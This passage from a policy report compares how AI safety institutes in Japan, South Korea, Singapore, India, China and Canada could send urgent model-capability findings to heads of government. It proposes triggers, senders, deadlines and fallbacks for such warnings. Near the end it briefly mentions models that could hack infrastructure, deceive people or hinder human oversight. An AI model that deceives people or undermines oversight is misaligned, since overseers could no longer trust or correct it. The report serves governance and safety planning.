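That is the President's own party. For 2027 the ministry planned to spend 6.1 trillion won on developing models, computing power and data, and 27.4 billion won, or 0.3% of its total budget, on safety and trust. The safety budget has to cover work on deepfakes and ethics as well as testing. It would rise 36% from the year before, while spending on performance and infrastructure would rise 116%. As in Britain before DSIT was abolished, the minister who would hear the institute's warnings is also responsible for promoting AI.

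Military AI will probably have a separate reporting chain. The Basic Act does not apply to AI for defence or national security purposes, and a defence procurement research body has begun planning a safety organisation for it, according to ZDNet Korea's *군사용 AI 법적 공백 메운다…국방 AI 안전연구조직 밑그림 본격화*. The institute at ETRI can still test whether an ordinary commercial model threatens national security, as Jung saw. But if the armed forces used the same model, two organisations under different ministries might each hold only part of the relevant evidence.

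### The President's AI committee

South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee began work on 8 September 2025. The President chairs it, and it changed from an advisory body to a statutory one when the Basic Act took effect, Digital Today reported. By March 2026 it had grown to 127 outside experts, ten subcommittees, two special committees and a task force, according to ZDNet Korea's *국가AI전략위, 몸집 키운다…'AI 3대 강국' 도약 박차*.

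One of the special committees covers security and was due to work with the National Security Office (the President's security staff) "and others" on AI safety and cyber defence. ZDNet Korea did not say whether the others include the National Intelligence Service. It is also unclear whether the institute takes part. If it does, a committee member could alert the National Security Office to a finding, but the announced cooperation concerns policy and did not include a procedure for alerts.

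The full committee meets rarely. Its second and third plenary meetings, in February and on 6 November 2026, were almost nine months apart. Park (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, reported that about 60 people attended the third and that one of the vice-chairs, Ha Jung-woo, ran it instead of the President. The heads of related agencies were there, possibly including the institute's. Members approved seven new task forces and a framework for future AI laws. One of the framework's principles is an immediate response when AI causes harm, but the framework is meant to guide people who draft laws.

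Two smaller channels look more promising. The first is Bae Kyung-hoon, who in June 2026 was science minister, deputy prime minister and a vice-chair of the committee (Money Today, *국가AI전략위 성과 발표…배경훈 "AI 정책 지속 점검·지원*, 2026). He headed the institute's ministry and, as a senior member of the government, could speak to the President without waiting for a plenary meeting. The second is a council of the ministries' chief AI officers, who rank as vice-ministers. The President's senior secretary for AI chairs it, according to the committee's national AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). A vice-minister at the science ministry who heard about a finding would therefore already know someone in the President's office to call.

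### Why the councils are a poor route for a warning

Evidence from Japan and South Korea suggests that an institute cannot reach a prime minister or president through a council which that person chairs.

| | Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters | South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who presents or runs the business | The minister for AI strategy, with Japan's Cabinet Office handling the paperwork | A vice-chair ran the plenary meeting of November 2026 |
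| How often it has met | Five times in ten months | Three plenary meetings in fourteen months |
| Who attends | Ministers and senior officials | Officials, agency heads and outside experts |
| The institute's place | No seat in the law | No seat in the published accounts of its structure |
| Meetings at short notice | Possible, since the law sets no schedule | No published procedure |

Takaichi could probably assemble her ministers within hours, and so could a Korean president. But a tester cannot call a meeting of either council. Someone would have to persuade the chair that a meeting was necessary, and by then the chair would already know about the finding. A council can help a head of government decide how to respond and give orders to several ministries at once, but only after the warning has arrived by another route.

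Secrecy is also a problem for the Korean committee, because a result that explains how a model broke into a network should not be shown to dozens of professors and company executives. The Japanese headquarters is better in this respect because all its members are ministers, although a ten-minute meeting leaves little time to explain the caveats.

The councils may still help indirectly. Ministers who have approved a plan to strengthen an institute are less likely to ignore its first urgent message, and their officials will have met the people who run it.

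### The two chains, step by step

In Japan, the formal chain runs through IPA and its two supervising ministries.

| Step | What supports it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Testers to the director, Akiko Murakami | The institute's organisation chart of July 2026 | Written terms |
| Director to IPA's president | The institute's place inside IPA | Written terms, but vague |
| IPA's president to METI and the Digital Agency | IPA's legal status as an incorporated administrative agency | Statute |
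| Ministers to the Prime Minister | The Constitution | Firmer than statute |
| **Other lines** | | |
| Institute to the 12 ministries | The organisation chart and the liaison meeting's rules | Written terms, for plans and results |
| Institute to the NSS and the NCO | The steering committee's rules of 2025 | Written terms, with no duty to report findings |
| IPA's president to the Prime Minister's headquarters | Article 25 of the AI law | Statute, but only on request |

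The South Korean chain may have one more step, depending on the NST's role.

| Step | What supports it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Testers to the institute's director | Ordinary employment at ETRI | Written terms |
| Director to ETRI's president | The science minister's decision of 2024 to open the institute there | Written terms |
| ETRI to the science ministry, probably through the NST | ZDNet Korea's account of the NST's reports to the ministry | Press report only, though the legal basis is probably firmer |
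| Science minister to the President | The Constitution | Firmer than statute |
| **Other lines** | | |
| Institute directly to the science minister | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Statute |
| Ministries' AI officers to the President's senior secretary for AI | The action plan of February 2026 | Written terms |
| Security special committee to the National Security Office | The committee's reorganisation of March 2026 | Written terms, for cooperation only |

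South Korea's institute has the stronger legal basis, because an article of the Act connects it with a minister who can speak to the President. Japan's institute has better everyday contact with security officials, some of whom sit on its steering committee. The Japanese chain is weakest just above the director, who has to consider a host agency, two supervising ministries and ten other ministries. Each of these bodies could assume that another was dealing with the problem, as could Ian Hogarth's two superiors in Britain.

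## Answering through several bodies at once: Singapore, India, China and Canada

In Singapore, India, China and Canada, one organisation holds the title of AI safety institute while universities, research councils or companies do much of the work. Each country has senior politicians who could take a warning to the head of government, but it is often unclear who would have to warn them, because the people who run the tests may not work for the government. Canada's arrangements are the clearest of the four, but even there the government got access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, through its cyber security agency rather than the institute.

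### What changes when the testers work elsewhere

South Korea's institute is inside one laboratory, ETRI, so its testers, their director and the director's superior all have the same employer. In a distributed institute, the organisation named as the institute pays or persuades others to do the research. For example, a ministry might sign an agreement with a research council, which then gives grants to university groups.

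Working this way lets governments start quickly and use experts who would never join the civil service. Like the American government, smaller countries probably struggle to match industry pay.

Suppose the tester in the hospital case is a university researcher with a government grant. Her dean is her superior but may never have heard of the project. The research council can ask her for progress reports and refuse to renew the grant, but it probably can't order her to repeat the test on Saturday. The official in charge of the institute has the most use for the result, but she doesn't work for him. Unless her grant agreement requires her to call one of them, she could wait until Monday, three days before the model's release, without breaking any rule.

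University researchers are usually freer to publish than civil servants. This could help a warning get out, since a minister has less power to silence a professor than an official. But a researcher may prefer to save a striking result for a conference paper, which can take months. She may also lack a security clearance, so an intelligence agency could not easily tell her if it knew that the model she had tested had already attacked a real network.

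### Singapore: a university centre with a second title

Singapore's institute is part of Nanyang Technological University (NTU). In June 2022 Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information, announced that the media and technology regulator IMDA had appointed NTU to set up a Digital Trust Centre to study "trust technologies", such as tools that protect privacy. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a public funder of science, would invest 50 million Singapore dollars in it, according to AppliedHE's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. On 22 May 2024 IMDA also made the centre the country's AI Safety Institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

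IMDA therefore chose the institute, helps fund its host and takes part in its work. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the centre drives the country's AI safety efforts "in partnership with" IMDA. That wording leaves open whether IMDA can give the centre orders. IMDA could presumably withdraw the title or let the grant lapse, so it has a strong influence on the centre's annual plans, but not necessarily on what its staff do at short notice.

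The Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* lists other aims, such as helping industry go digital and training specialists, and the centre's grant began almost 20 months before the centre became the safety institute. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* gives the institute a contact address at the university, so a foreign tester with an urgent question for Singapore might first write to a university mailbox.

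The Digital Trust Centre says the Singapore AI Safety Institute's job is to give "science-based input" to the country's work on AI governance. This is a way of notifying the government, but it suits drafting policy better than responding to an emergency. The institute also plans to work with "government agencies", which it does not name. A finding about hacking ought to reach the Cyber Security Agency, which protects Singapore's networks, but this wording leaves unclear who would have to send it.

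The reporting line above IMDA is much firmer. IMDA is a statutory board under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, meaning a public body that Parliament created by law. Teo was still the minister, under that new title, when TechNode Global reported on her plans for a Singaporean language model. She had announced the centre in 2022, so she would already know what it was.

| Step | What supports it | Grade |
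|---|---|---|
| Testers to the head of the Digital Trust Centre | Presumably employment at NTU | Written terms |
| Centre to NTU's leaders | The university's role as host | Written terms |
| Centre to IMDA | The appointment of 2022, the grant and the designation of 2024 | Written terms for money and partnership; command unsettled |
| IMDA to its ministry | The law that created IMDA | Statute |
| Minister to the Prime Minister | The Constitution | Firmer than statute |

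The centre has two possible superiors, NTU and IMDA, which would probably react differently to an alarming result. NTU's leaders could check the science but have no particular duty to warn the government. IMDA reports to a minister but may not employ anyone who saw the test.

### India: a hub, its spokes and a governance group

India's institute grew out of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) to expand the country's AI industry. In January 2025 the mission announced that the institute would have a hub and spokes. Universities, research institutions and private companies would join the hub and take on projects in the mission's "Safe and Trusted" programme, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). At the same event Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, announced access to more than 18,000 GPUs, the chips for training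 and running AI models.

Abhishek Singh, the official between the institute and the ministry's leaders, had many other duties. In January 2025 he was both the mission's chief executive and an additional secretary at MeitY, a senior civil service rank. By November he was also director general of the National Informatics Centre, which provides the government's computer systems. Holding posts in both the mission and the ministry did help with urgent findings, because a result that reached him as head of the mission had also reached the ministry. Only S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, ranked between him and the minister.

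Getting a finding from a spoke to the hub is the harder step. A university group that takes on one project has its own management and may have little contact with Delhi between reports. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, listed start-ups and industry as well as universities among the institute's participants. A company that runs a test could have a commercial interest in the result, perhaps because it sells products built on the same model.

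The magazine also listed unnamed "government bodies", which may or may not include the National Security Council Secretariat, the staff of the security council that the Prime Minister chairs. The institute's work at the time was partly building tools and frameworks, so it may have had few findings that the council's staff needed to see.

#### The institute's place in the national guidelines

In November 2025 the IT ministry, MeitY, published India's national policy on AI risks, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The guidelines treat the AI Safety Institute and an AI Governance Group as separate institutions. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, also lists a third new body, the Technology & Policy Expert Committee.

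Lukmaan IAS's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a summary for people preparing for civil service exams, describes the governance group as a permanent body that coordinates policy across agencies. The expert committee of scientists, lawyers and officials briefs the group on emerging risks, and the institute does research and safety tests. If this account is right, a finding would normally go from the institute to the committee and then to the group. Like the councils in Japan and South Korea, these bodies are better suited to dealing with slow trends than with emergencies.

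India has wanted better coordination between ministries for some time. The National Bureau of Asian Research (2025) noted that an earlier report on AI guidelines had proposed a committee for this purpose.

Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, launched the guidelines with two senior officials from his office, according to Construction World's *India Unveils National AI Governance Guidelines*. Sood's office advises the Prime Minister and the cabinet on science, so he could explain a complicated test result to them better than most ministers could. His part in the launch shows that his office cared about the policy, but it does not make him the institute's superior or oblige anyone there to call him.

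| Step | What supports it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at a spoke to their own managers | Employment at a university, institute or company | Written terms |
| Spoke to the hub | Projects under the IndiaAI Mission | Written terms for project work; urgent findings unsettled |
| Hub to the mission's chief executive | The announcement of January 2025 | Written terms |
| Chief executive to the ministry's secretary and minister | His post as additional secretary | Written terms |
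| Minister to the Prime Minister | The Constitution | Firmer than statute |
| **Other line** | | |
| Expert committee to the AI Governance Group | A summary by an exam-coaching site | Press report only |

### China: a counterpart made of many institutions

China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It began in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, describes it more accurately as a research network on AI development and safety.

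Observers call the Chinese body a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes partly because it presented itself as one. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, it claimed to be "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with AI security research institutions abroad, and an official list of summit events called it the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautiously called it a "self-described counterpart", while IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* called it China's official counterpart.

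IAPS, an American think tank on AI policy, searched public sources for institutions with links to the Chinese government that did work similar to that of the British and American institutes. It later noted that CnAISDA was a network of several institutions, most of which were already in its study. So China had people who could do this work before it had an association to represent them.

A network may also have settled a rivalry between Beijing and Shanghai, or at least postponed it, because the national government did not have to choose between them. Before CnAISDA existed, ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* reported that each city had set up a local body resembling an AI safety institute and that both bodies hoped to be promoted to the national level. The Beijing body hosted the British institute for a meeting in October 2024 and shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI".

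#### Which part of the state stands behind it

According to DigiChina, the Chinese government had apparently put CnAISDA forward, but details were scarce. The association's website was only in English, which suggests that its founders were thinking mainly of foreign readers. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, says that the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer gave CnAISDA a chance to meet foreign counterparts. Such an association could be a good place for London or Singapore to send a warning, even if it had no duty to warn China's own leaders.

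Many Chinese state bodies have an interest in AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a paper on talks between the United States and China, lists the internet regulator, the economic planning commission, the armed forces and the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and the police. It also lists CnAISDA, as an "emerging" technical network, but does not place it under any of them. The paper concludes that Beijing still lacks "a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

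That conclusion concerns authority more than skill. If a laboratory in the network discovered that a Chinese model could take over a hospital's computers, it would presumably tell whichever ministry, academy or city government supervises it. The internet regulator might want to stop the release, while the industry ministry might worry about falling behind American companies. The association would not obviously have the authority to settle the matter or take it to higher officials.

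In China, the premier heads the government, but Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party, outranks him. A warning could reach the premier by a good route and still not reach Xi, who makes the decision.

This report grades CnAISDA's role as a contact for foreign institutes as "written terms" because it rests on the association's own description and the summit's list. Each member's staff probably have a clear superior inside their own institution. No document cited here establishes which ministry, if any, can give CnAISDA orders, or who would have to pass its findings to the premier or to Xi, so this report does not grade those steps.

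If a British tester found something dangerous in a Chinese model, CnAISDA would be an obvious organisation to call, but the tester could not be sure that anyone there could stop the release. The Asia Society paper predicts that talks between the two powers will produce several layers of contact over at least a year or two, including channels between technical evaluators, overseen by security and diplomatic officials. The evaluators would first need authority from their own governments.

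### Canada: an office in a ministry and two research arms

Canada created its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Its English abbreviation, CAISI, was also the American centre's until autumn 2026, but the two have no organisational connection. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in Parliament, explains how the Canadian institute works.

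The institute has a dedicated office inside the innovation department, which coordinates policy and deals with other countries. Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, answers for it. Two other organisations manage most of its research:

- The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation based in Canada, manages work that researchers propose themselves. It does this under a contribution agreement, a contract for government funding.
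- The National Research Council (NRC), the government's own research body, carries out projects that the government chooses. A memorandum of understanding with the department governs this work.

#### Which research arm would find something urgent

Researchers on CIFAR's side study subjects such as misinformation, fake evidence in the justice system and bias against dialects. These projects matter to the public, but few are likely to produce a finding that the Prime Minister needs to hear urgently. The government gave CIFAR 27 million dollars for this stream, equal to more than half of the institute's original budget.

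A research council guides CIFAR's programme. It includes researchers and representatives of CIFAR, the NRC and Canada's three national AI institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). Members of such a council can advise the government on which research matters most, but with five organisations involved, the council would be a slow way to report an urgent finding.

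An urgent finding is more likely to come from the institute's work at the NRC. By the time of the briefing note, the institute had started 13 projects there, including work on the risks of autonomous agents and on new tests for AI models. Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* reported that, at the launch, the government gave cybersecurity as an example of the priorities these projects would serve. The NRC is a public body, so a finding there would begin inside the state. It would still have to reach the innovation department, and the briefing note describes no duty to send it at once.

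The government plans to do more testing. In June 2026, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promised the institute another 50 million dollars for tracking emerging risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". A speaker told the Commons industry committee that this doubled the institute's budget, according to a Government of Canada transcript. If the evaluations are transparent, some findings could also reach the Prime Minister through the press.

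#### What the minister can order

Solomon used his authority over the institute after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT the previous year because of worrying conversations, but had not told the police. In March Solomon met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and announced that he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and give his office technical advice. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) carried his statement. As the minister who answers for the institute, he was effectively giving an order. The advice would go straight to his office, which shows that the institute can reach him quickly when he is waiting for a result.

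The information he gave the public was less reliable. On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). On 30 April he told reporters that the process was not finished and that the institute was still working out exactly what OpenAI would provide, as Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* reported. He may have spoken too soon, or an important detail may have been lost between the institute and his office. Either mistake would be more serious if the finding concerned a model due for release within days.

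Solomon, like his counterparts elsewhere, also has to promote AI. The June strategy aims to raise the share of Canadian businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. In October Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the government would invest 1.6 billion dollars in Cohere, a Canadian developer of advanced models. The institute already had an agreement with Cohere to cooperate on safety research and testing. If that work uncovered a dangerous ability, the warning would go to a government with money in the company. The investment might get the warning attention faster, but it would also give ministers a financial motive to hope the warning was wrong.

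#### A separate line for the cyber agency

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency. In June 2026 Solomon confirmed that Canada had gained access to Mythos through the Cyber Centre, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software. Solomon said the access would help cyber defenders understand vulnerabilities and test systems, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. He did not mention the safety institute.

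The choice of the Cyber Centre made sense because its staff can repair government systems and the institute's researchers cannot. But defenders use a model to look for holes in their own networks, which is a narrower task than testing everything the model can do. The institute may have had access through another arrangement. If it did not, Canada's government could use one of the year's most capable hacking models even though its own testing body had not examined it.

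By law, CSE answers to the defence minister, not to Solomon. David McGuinty, who held that post, told reporters what CSE had found after hackers with AI tools broke into government networks in November (The Canadian Press' *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase* (2026)). Two days later, Solomon gave the institute $2 million for research on cyber defence. When reporters asked whether CSE also needed more money, he did not answer directly and suggested that Carney might soon have more to say, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

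The 2025 briefing note mentions neither CSE nor the Prime Minister's national security adviser, the official who brings him security and intelligence matters. In the June strategy, the government promised to work with developers of the most advanced models against cyber and national security threats, but it listed this separately from the institute's new funding and did not name the body responsible. BetaKit's *Canada’s new national security strategy puts tech front and centre* reported that in the national security strategy that followed in October, the government named advanced AI as a challenge and promised to strengthen CSE.

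CSE may be the first Canadian body to receive some warnings from abroad. On 13 October 2026 Canada and Britain renewed an agreement under which their institutes share information about advanced models and may coordinate tests. For sensitive reports, they will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The Five Eyes are an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, and CSE is one of Canada's members. CSE could therefore receive a secret British finding and pass it to the defence minister before anyone shared it with the Canadian institute, which might understand the test best.

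| Step | What supports it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers to CIFAR, or project teams to the NRC | Grant terms and employment | Written terms |
| CIFAR and the NRC to the institute's office | A contribution agreement and a memorandum | Written terms for research; urgent findings unsettled |
| Institute's office to the department's senior officials | The office's place in the department; the 2025 note names no official | Written terms, but incomplete |
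| Department to Evan Solomon | His responsibility for the institute in Parliament | Written terms |
| Solomon to the Prime Minister | Long-standing constitutional practice | Custom, but very firm |
| **Other lines** | | |
| Cyber Centre and CSE to the defence minister | The law that governs CSE | Statute |
| British institute to Canada | The partnership of October 2026 | Written terms |
| Institute to CSE or the national security adviser | Neither appears in the 2025 note | Unsettled |

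The department could fill the gap in the third row by naming the official to whom the institute's head reports. One candidate is Mark Schaan, the department's associate deputy minister, who explained its AI work to a Canadian Senate committee. Canadian deputy ministers are civil servants, despite the title, so Schaan would still have to take the finding to Solomon.

The lack of a link with CSE would matter least for a finding about hacking, because CSE might discover the same thing through its own access to models and tell the defence minister. The institute also studies systems that could "hinder human oversight", according to the department's page on the *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. CSE has less reason to look for that danger, so a finding about it would probably reach Carney only through Solomon.

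## What a defined route for an urgent finding would contain

A defined route for an urgent finding has five parts: a trigger, a named sender, a named recipient, a time limit and a fallback for when someone is absent or refuses. None of the main published texts on the American, British, Japanese and South Korean institutes contains all five. These countries have well-practised procedures for national emergencies, but someone has to report the finding before those procedures can be used.

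### The five parts

For the hospital case, with a test result on Friday evening and a release planned for the following Thursday, the government could have adopted a rule like this:

If a test suggests that an unreleased model can shut down an essential service without human help, the institute's director must telephone the prime minister's duty secretary within six hours of the first result. If the director does not answer within an hour, or decides not to call, the tester must make the call. If the duty secretary does not confirm within two hours that the prime minister knows, the caller must telephone the head of the civil service.

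Under this rule the prime minister would know by early Saturday morning, five days before the release.

The trigger is the result that starts the procedure, whether or not anyone is alarmed. Without a trigger, the director could point out that the model failed in six of its ten runs and ask for fifty more, which would be good science but could take until Wednesday.

A good trigger is hard to write. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), a proposal for an American warning system, reports that several experts worried about slow growth in capabilities. Officials who react only to sudden jumps may miss a model that gets slightly more dangerous with every version. People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) warns that such disagreements can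 block action. The rule above therefore uses the word "suggests" and lets one person decide.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a severity scale that could serve as a model. In its 2025 review, the centre classed 204 of 429 cyber incidents as "nationally significant", according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. That is almost four a week, far too many to call a prime minister about each one. The threshold for AI findings would have to be as high as the scale's top category, "national cyber emergency", and there would also have to be a way to rate harm that has only happened in a simulation.

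If no one is assigned to report an urgent finding, the tester may assume that the director will call, while the director assumes that the ministry will. The rule should assign the task to a post rather than a named person, because people change jobs.

If the rule names no recipient, the warning may go to a shared mailbox or to an official who doesn't know what to do with it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in the US government: a staff member who received a worrying report about a model might not know whom to tell. Even the right senior official might dismiss the report for lack of technical background, especially if the dangerous ability was abstract, such as doing AI research. It would therefore help to have the tester join the director's call.

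Without a time limit, small delays can add up even when nobody is trying to hide anything. For example, the director repeats the test over the weekend and sends a summary to the ministry on Monday. An official there asks for clearer wording, the minister reads the new version on Wednesday night, and the developer releases the model the next morning. The time limit should start with the first result, because a limit that starts only after the institute has confirmed the finding puts no limit on how long confirmation can take.

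The fallback has to cover a director who is absent or who refuses to pass on the finding. Absence is easy to plan for with a list of deputies. Refusal is harder because the tester must be allowed to report the finding without her director's approval, which few organisations like. She needs that permission because the director may refuse for a bad reason, such as fear of embarrassing a minister who has just praised the developer. If he has a good reason, he can explain it to the duty secretary himself.

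### Reports, committees, contacts and publication

Annual reports and standing committees provide some of these parts, but a report comes out on a schedule rather than in response to a finding, and a committee normally hears a finding only if someone puts it on the agenda.

A personal relationship, such as Jade Leung's with the Prime Minister, can be faster than any written procedure, but it does not oblige anyone to call.

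The right to publish is different because the finder can use it without anyone's cooperation, which makes it a useful last resort when every superior refuses to act. But publication also informs attackers. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to give defenders as much time as possible before a dangerous ability became public, and they warned that researchers without a trusted channel might publish too early. A good private route would therefore also make a harmful publication less likely.

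### How the published texts compare

The table applies the five parts to the main published text, or texts, for each country.

| Text | Trigger | Sender | Recipient | Time limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum, October 2024 (withdrawn in June 2026) | Risks found in a first round of tests; for warning the developer, a model that could do significant public harm | The US centre | The National Security Adviser for the first tests; the developer for grave findings | Before the model's release, on one reading | None |
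| White House order, June 2026 | A secret threshold for hacking ability, which leads to a designation rather than a warning | The NSA director decides, with no duty to report upwards | Officials whom the director must consult; not the President | None for findings | None |
| UK institute's founding paper, 2023 | None | The institute | Policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public, as "appropriate" | None | None |
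| Japan's AI law, 2025 | A request from the AI Strategic Headquarters | The head of IPA, the institute's host | The headquarters, which the Prime Minister chairs | None | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | None for findings | The institute, by implication | The science minister, by implication | None | None |

Biden's memorandum came closest to defining such a route, but it is the only one of the five texts no longer in force. The Japanese law provides for the best recipient, but only for information that the headquarters requests. None of the texts includes a fallback, which is perhaps the easiest part to write.

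A government may have a route even where its cells are empty. Biden's memorandum had a classified annex on sensitive security matters, and Trump ordered one for its replacement. An institute may also have an unpublished internal call list. It makes sense to keep telephone numbers secret, along with any thresholds that a developer might try to stay just below. Governments could still disclose that a route exists and how fast it is meant to work, so that Parliament or Congress could ask whether the testers know about it.

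### The crisis machinery a finding could enter

A government can handle an urgent AI finding through its existing emergency systems, which have duty officers, secure rooms and a practised way of reaching the head of government.

#### Britain

British ministers and officials manage national emergencies through COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister or another senior minister usually chairs it. The department responsible for the subject in ordinary times normally leads the response, so the health department leads in a pandemic. Cabinet Office officials decide whether to activate COBR, in consultation with Downing Street and the lead department, so the AI institute's director could ask for a meeting but not call one.

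The lead-department rule is hard to apply to a capability finding. If a real hospital lost its network, the health department would have a strong claim to lead. But the hospital in the test was simulated, and the same model might be able to attack a bank or a power station, so it is less clear which department should lead. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office probably helps, because the Cabinet Office would settle that question.

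Mengesha and colleagues write that Britain's national risk register treats AI as a chronic driver of other risks rather than as a possible emergency of its own. The confidential assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. A new kind of AI accident could easily fall outside those limits because nobody can estimate its likelihood. But the government also tests its general ability to respond to emergencies. In 2026 it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities, so officials could add an AI scenario to an exercise they already run.

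#### The United States

The most obvious route for an urgent finding into the American system is through the National Security Council staff. Duty officers in the White House Situation Room can reach the National Security Adviser at any hour. The adviser can tell the President directly or convene the Principals Committee, where the most senior security officials meet without the President. The US centre's director can call the Situation Room like any other official, but Trump's published orders do not specify when he should.

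*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played the Principals Committee during an AI crisis. Because the players' task was to recommend a response, the exercise could show how officials decide once they meet, but not whether a tester's warning would have led them to meet.

An urgent finding could also go into the President's Daily Brief, a secret intelligence summary for the president and a few senior officials. The office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the brief, using material from the intelligence agencies. The US centre is not one of those agencies, so it would probably have to persuade the NSA or another agency to take up its finding. Jay Clayton could make this easier, since he oversees the brief and chairs the Super Intelligence Force. But a finding from Friday evening should not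 have to wait for the next edition, and presidents differ in how closely they follow the brief.

American emergency planners had given AI little attention when Wasil and colleagues examined their work in 2024. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA's) National Preparedness Report did not cover AI-related risks. The agency had a list of 32 core capabilities for emergencies of all kinds, and the researchers suggested adding AI to this system as a first step.

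#### Canada and Japan

In Canada, the Government Operations Centre at the public safety department watches for emergencies day and night and coordinates the federal response. Other departments can alert it. The Prime Minister's national security adviser can reach him more directly, but would first need to hear from the institute or from CSE.

In Japan, the Cabinet Information Collection Center receives urgent reports around the clock and passes them to the Prime Minister's office. The Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary for Crisis Management can convene the ministries in the crisis centre there. The system developed largely in response to earthquakes and other disasters, so its duty officers have much more practice handling reports of physical damage than test results.

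It is unclear whether Canadian or Japanese emergency plans mention AI. In either country, the institute could prepare for an emergency with little effort by giving its testers the duty officers' phone number and explaining to the officers in advance what a capability finding is.

### Proposals for an early-warning system

O'Brien and colleagues based their design on the way security researchers report software flaws, and developed it through interviews with 66 experts. It has three roles:

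- Finders discover that a model has a dangerous ability. They can be developers, outside researchers or government testers such as those at the American and British institutes.
- A coordinator, ideally inside the US government, receives the reports, sorts them by urgency and passes on the important ones.
- Defenders reduce the danger. They include government agencies, AI companies and, for biological risks, the companies that make synthetic DNA.

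In one example, a developer discovers halfway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who alerts the cyber defence agency CISA. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model, and the government later uses the model to find weaknesses for infrastructure operators to repair.

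For most findings, a working group of specialist agencies would handle the response. The President and the National Security Council would take over in very severe and urgent cases, such as a threat of hundreds of deaths. The researchers did not set a deadline but wanted Congress to give developers one. They cited a US law that gives infrastructure companies 72 hours to report cyber incidents to CISA, and guidelines that give federal agencies one hour.

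This design has a trigger, senders and recipients. The researchers also wanted a protected channel for whistleblowers, which would work as a partial fallback. They noted that no existing agency is clearly responsible for findings about a model's ability to deceive people or act on its own. The coordinator would handle those findings until the government found a better place for them.

In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered something similar, but with a different purpose. It gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse was to find and confirm software flaws and help distribute the fixes. Its staff would know whom to call at a power company, but they would work on weaknesses in the software under attack rather than the abilities of the attacking model.

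Wasil and colleagues divided the problem into detection, escalation and response. For detection, they proposed regular interviews with employees at the leading AI companies, government auditors inside the companies, and a hotline with staff who can recognise an AI emergency. For escalation, they proposed a special office that would alert the President and national security advisers, prepare plans with clear triggers and contact details, and hold regular drills to test the procedure. They did not set a deadline for alerting the President, but in their scenario of an AI system that rapidly improves itself, they wanted the government to halt development, secure the model and gather experts within 48 hours of the first warning signs.

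*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) contains a firmer time limit. Developers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident and keep it informed as the incident developed. Both sides would have named contacts, and there could be a telephone line open day and night. The agency would then coordinate any effort to contain the damage. This is close to a complete route from a company to an agency, but it would need a second step, with its own time limit, to reach a head of government.

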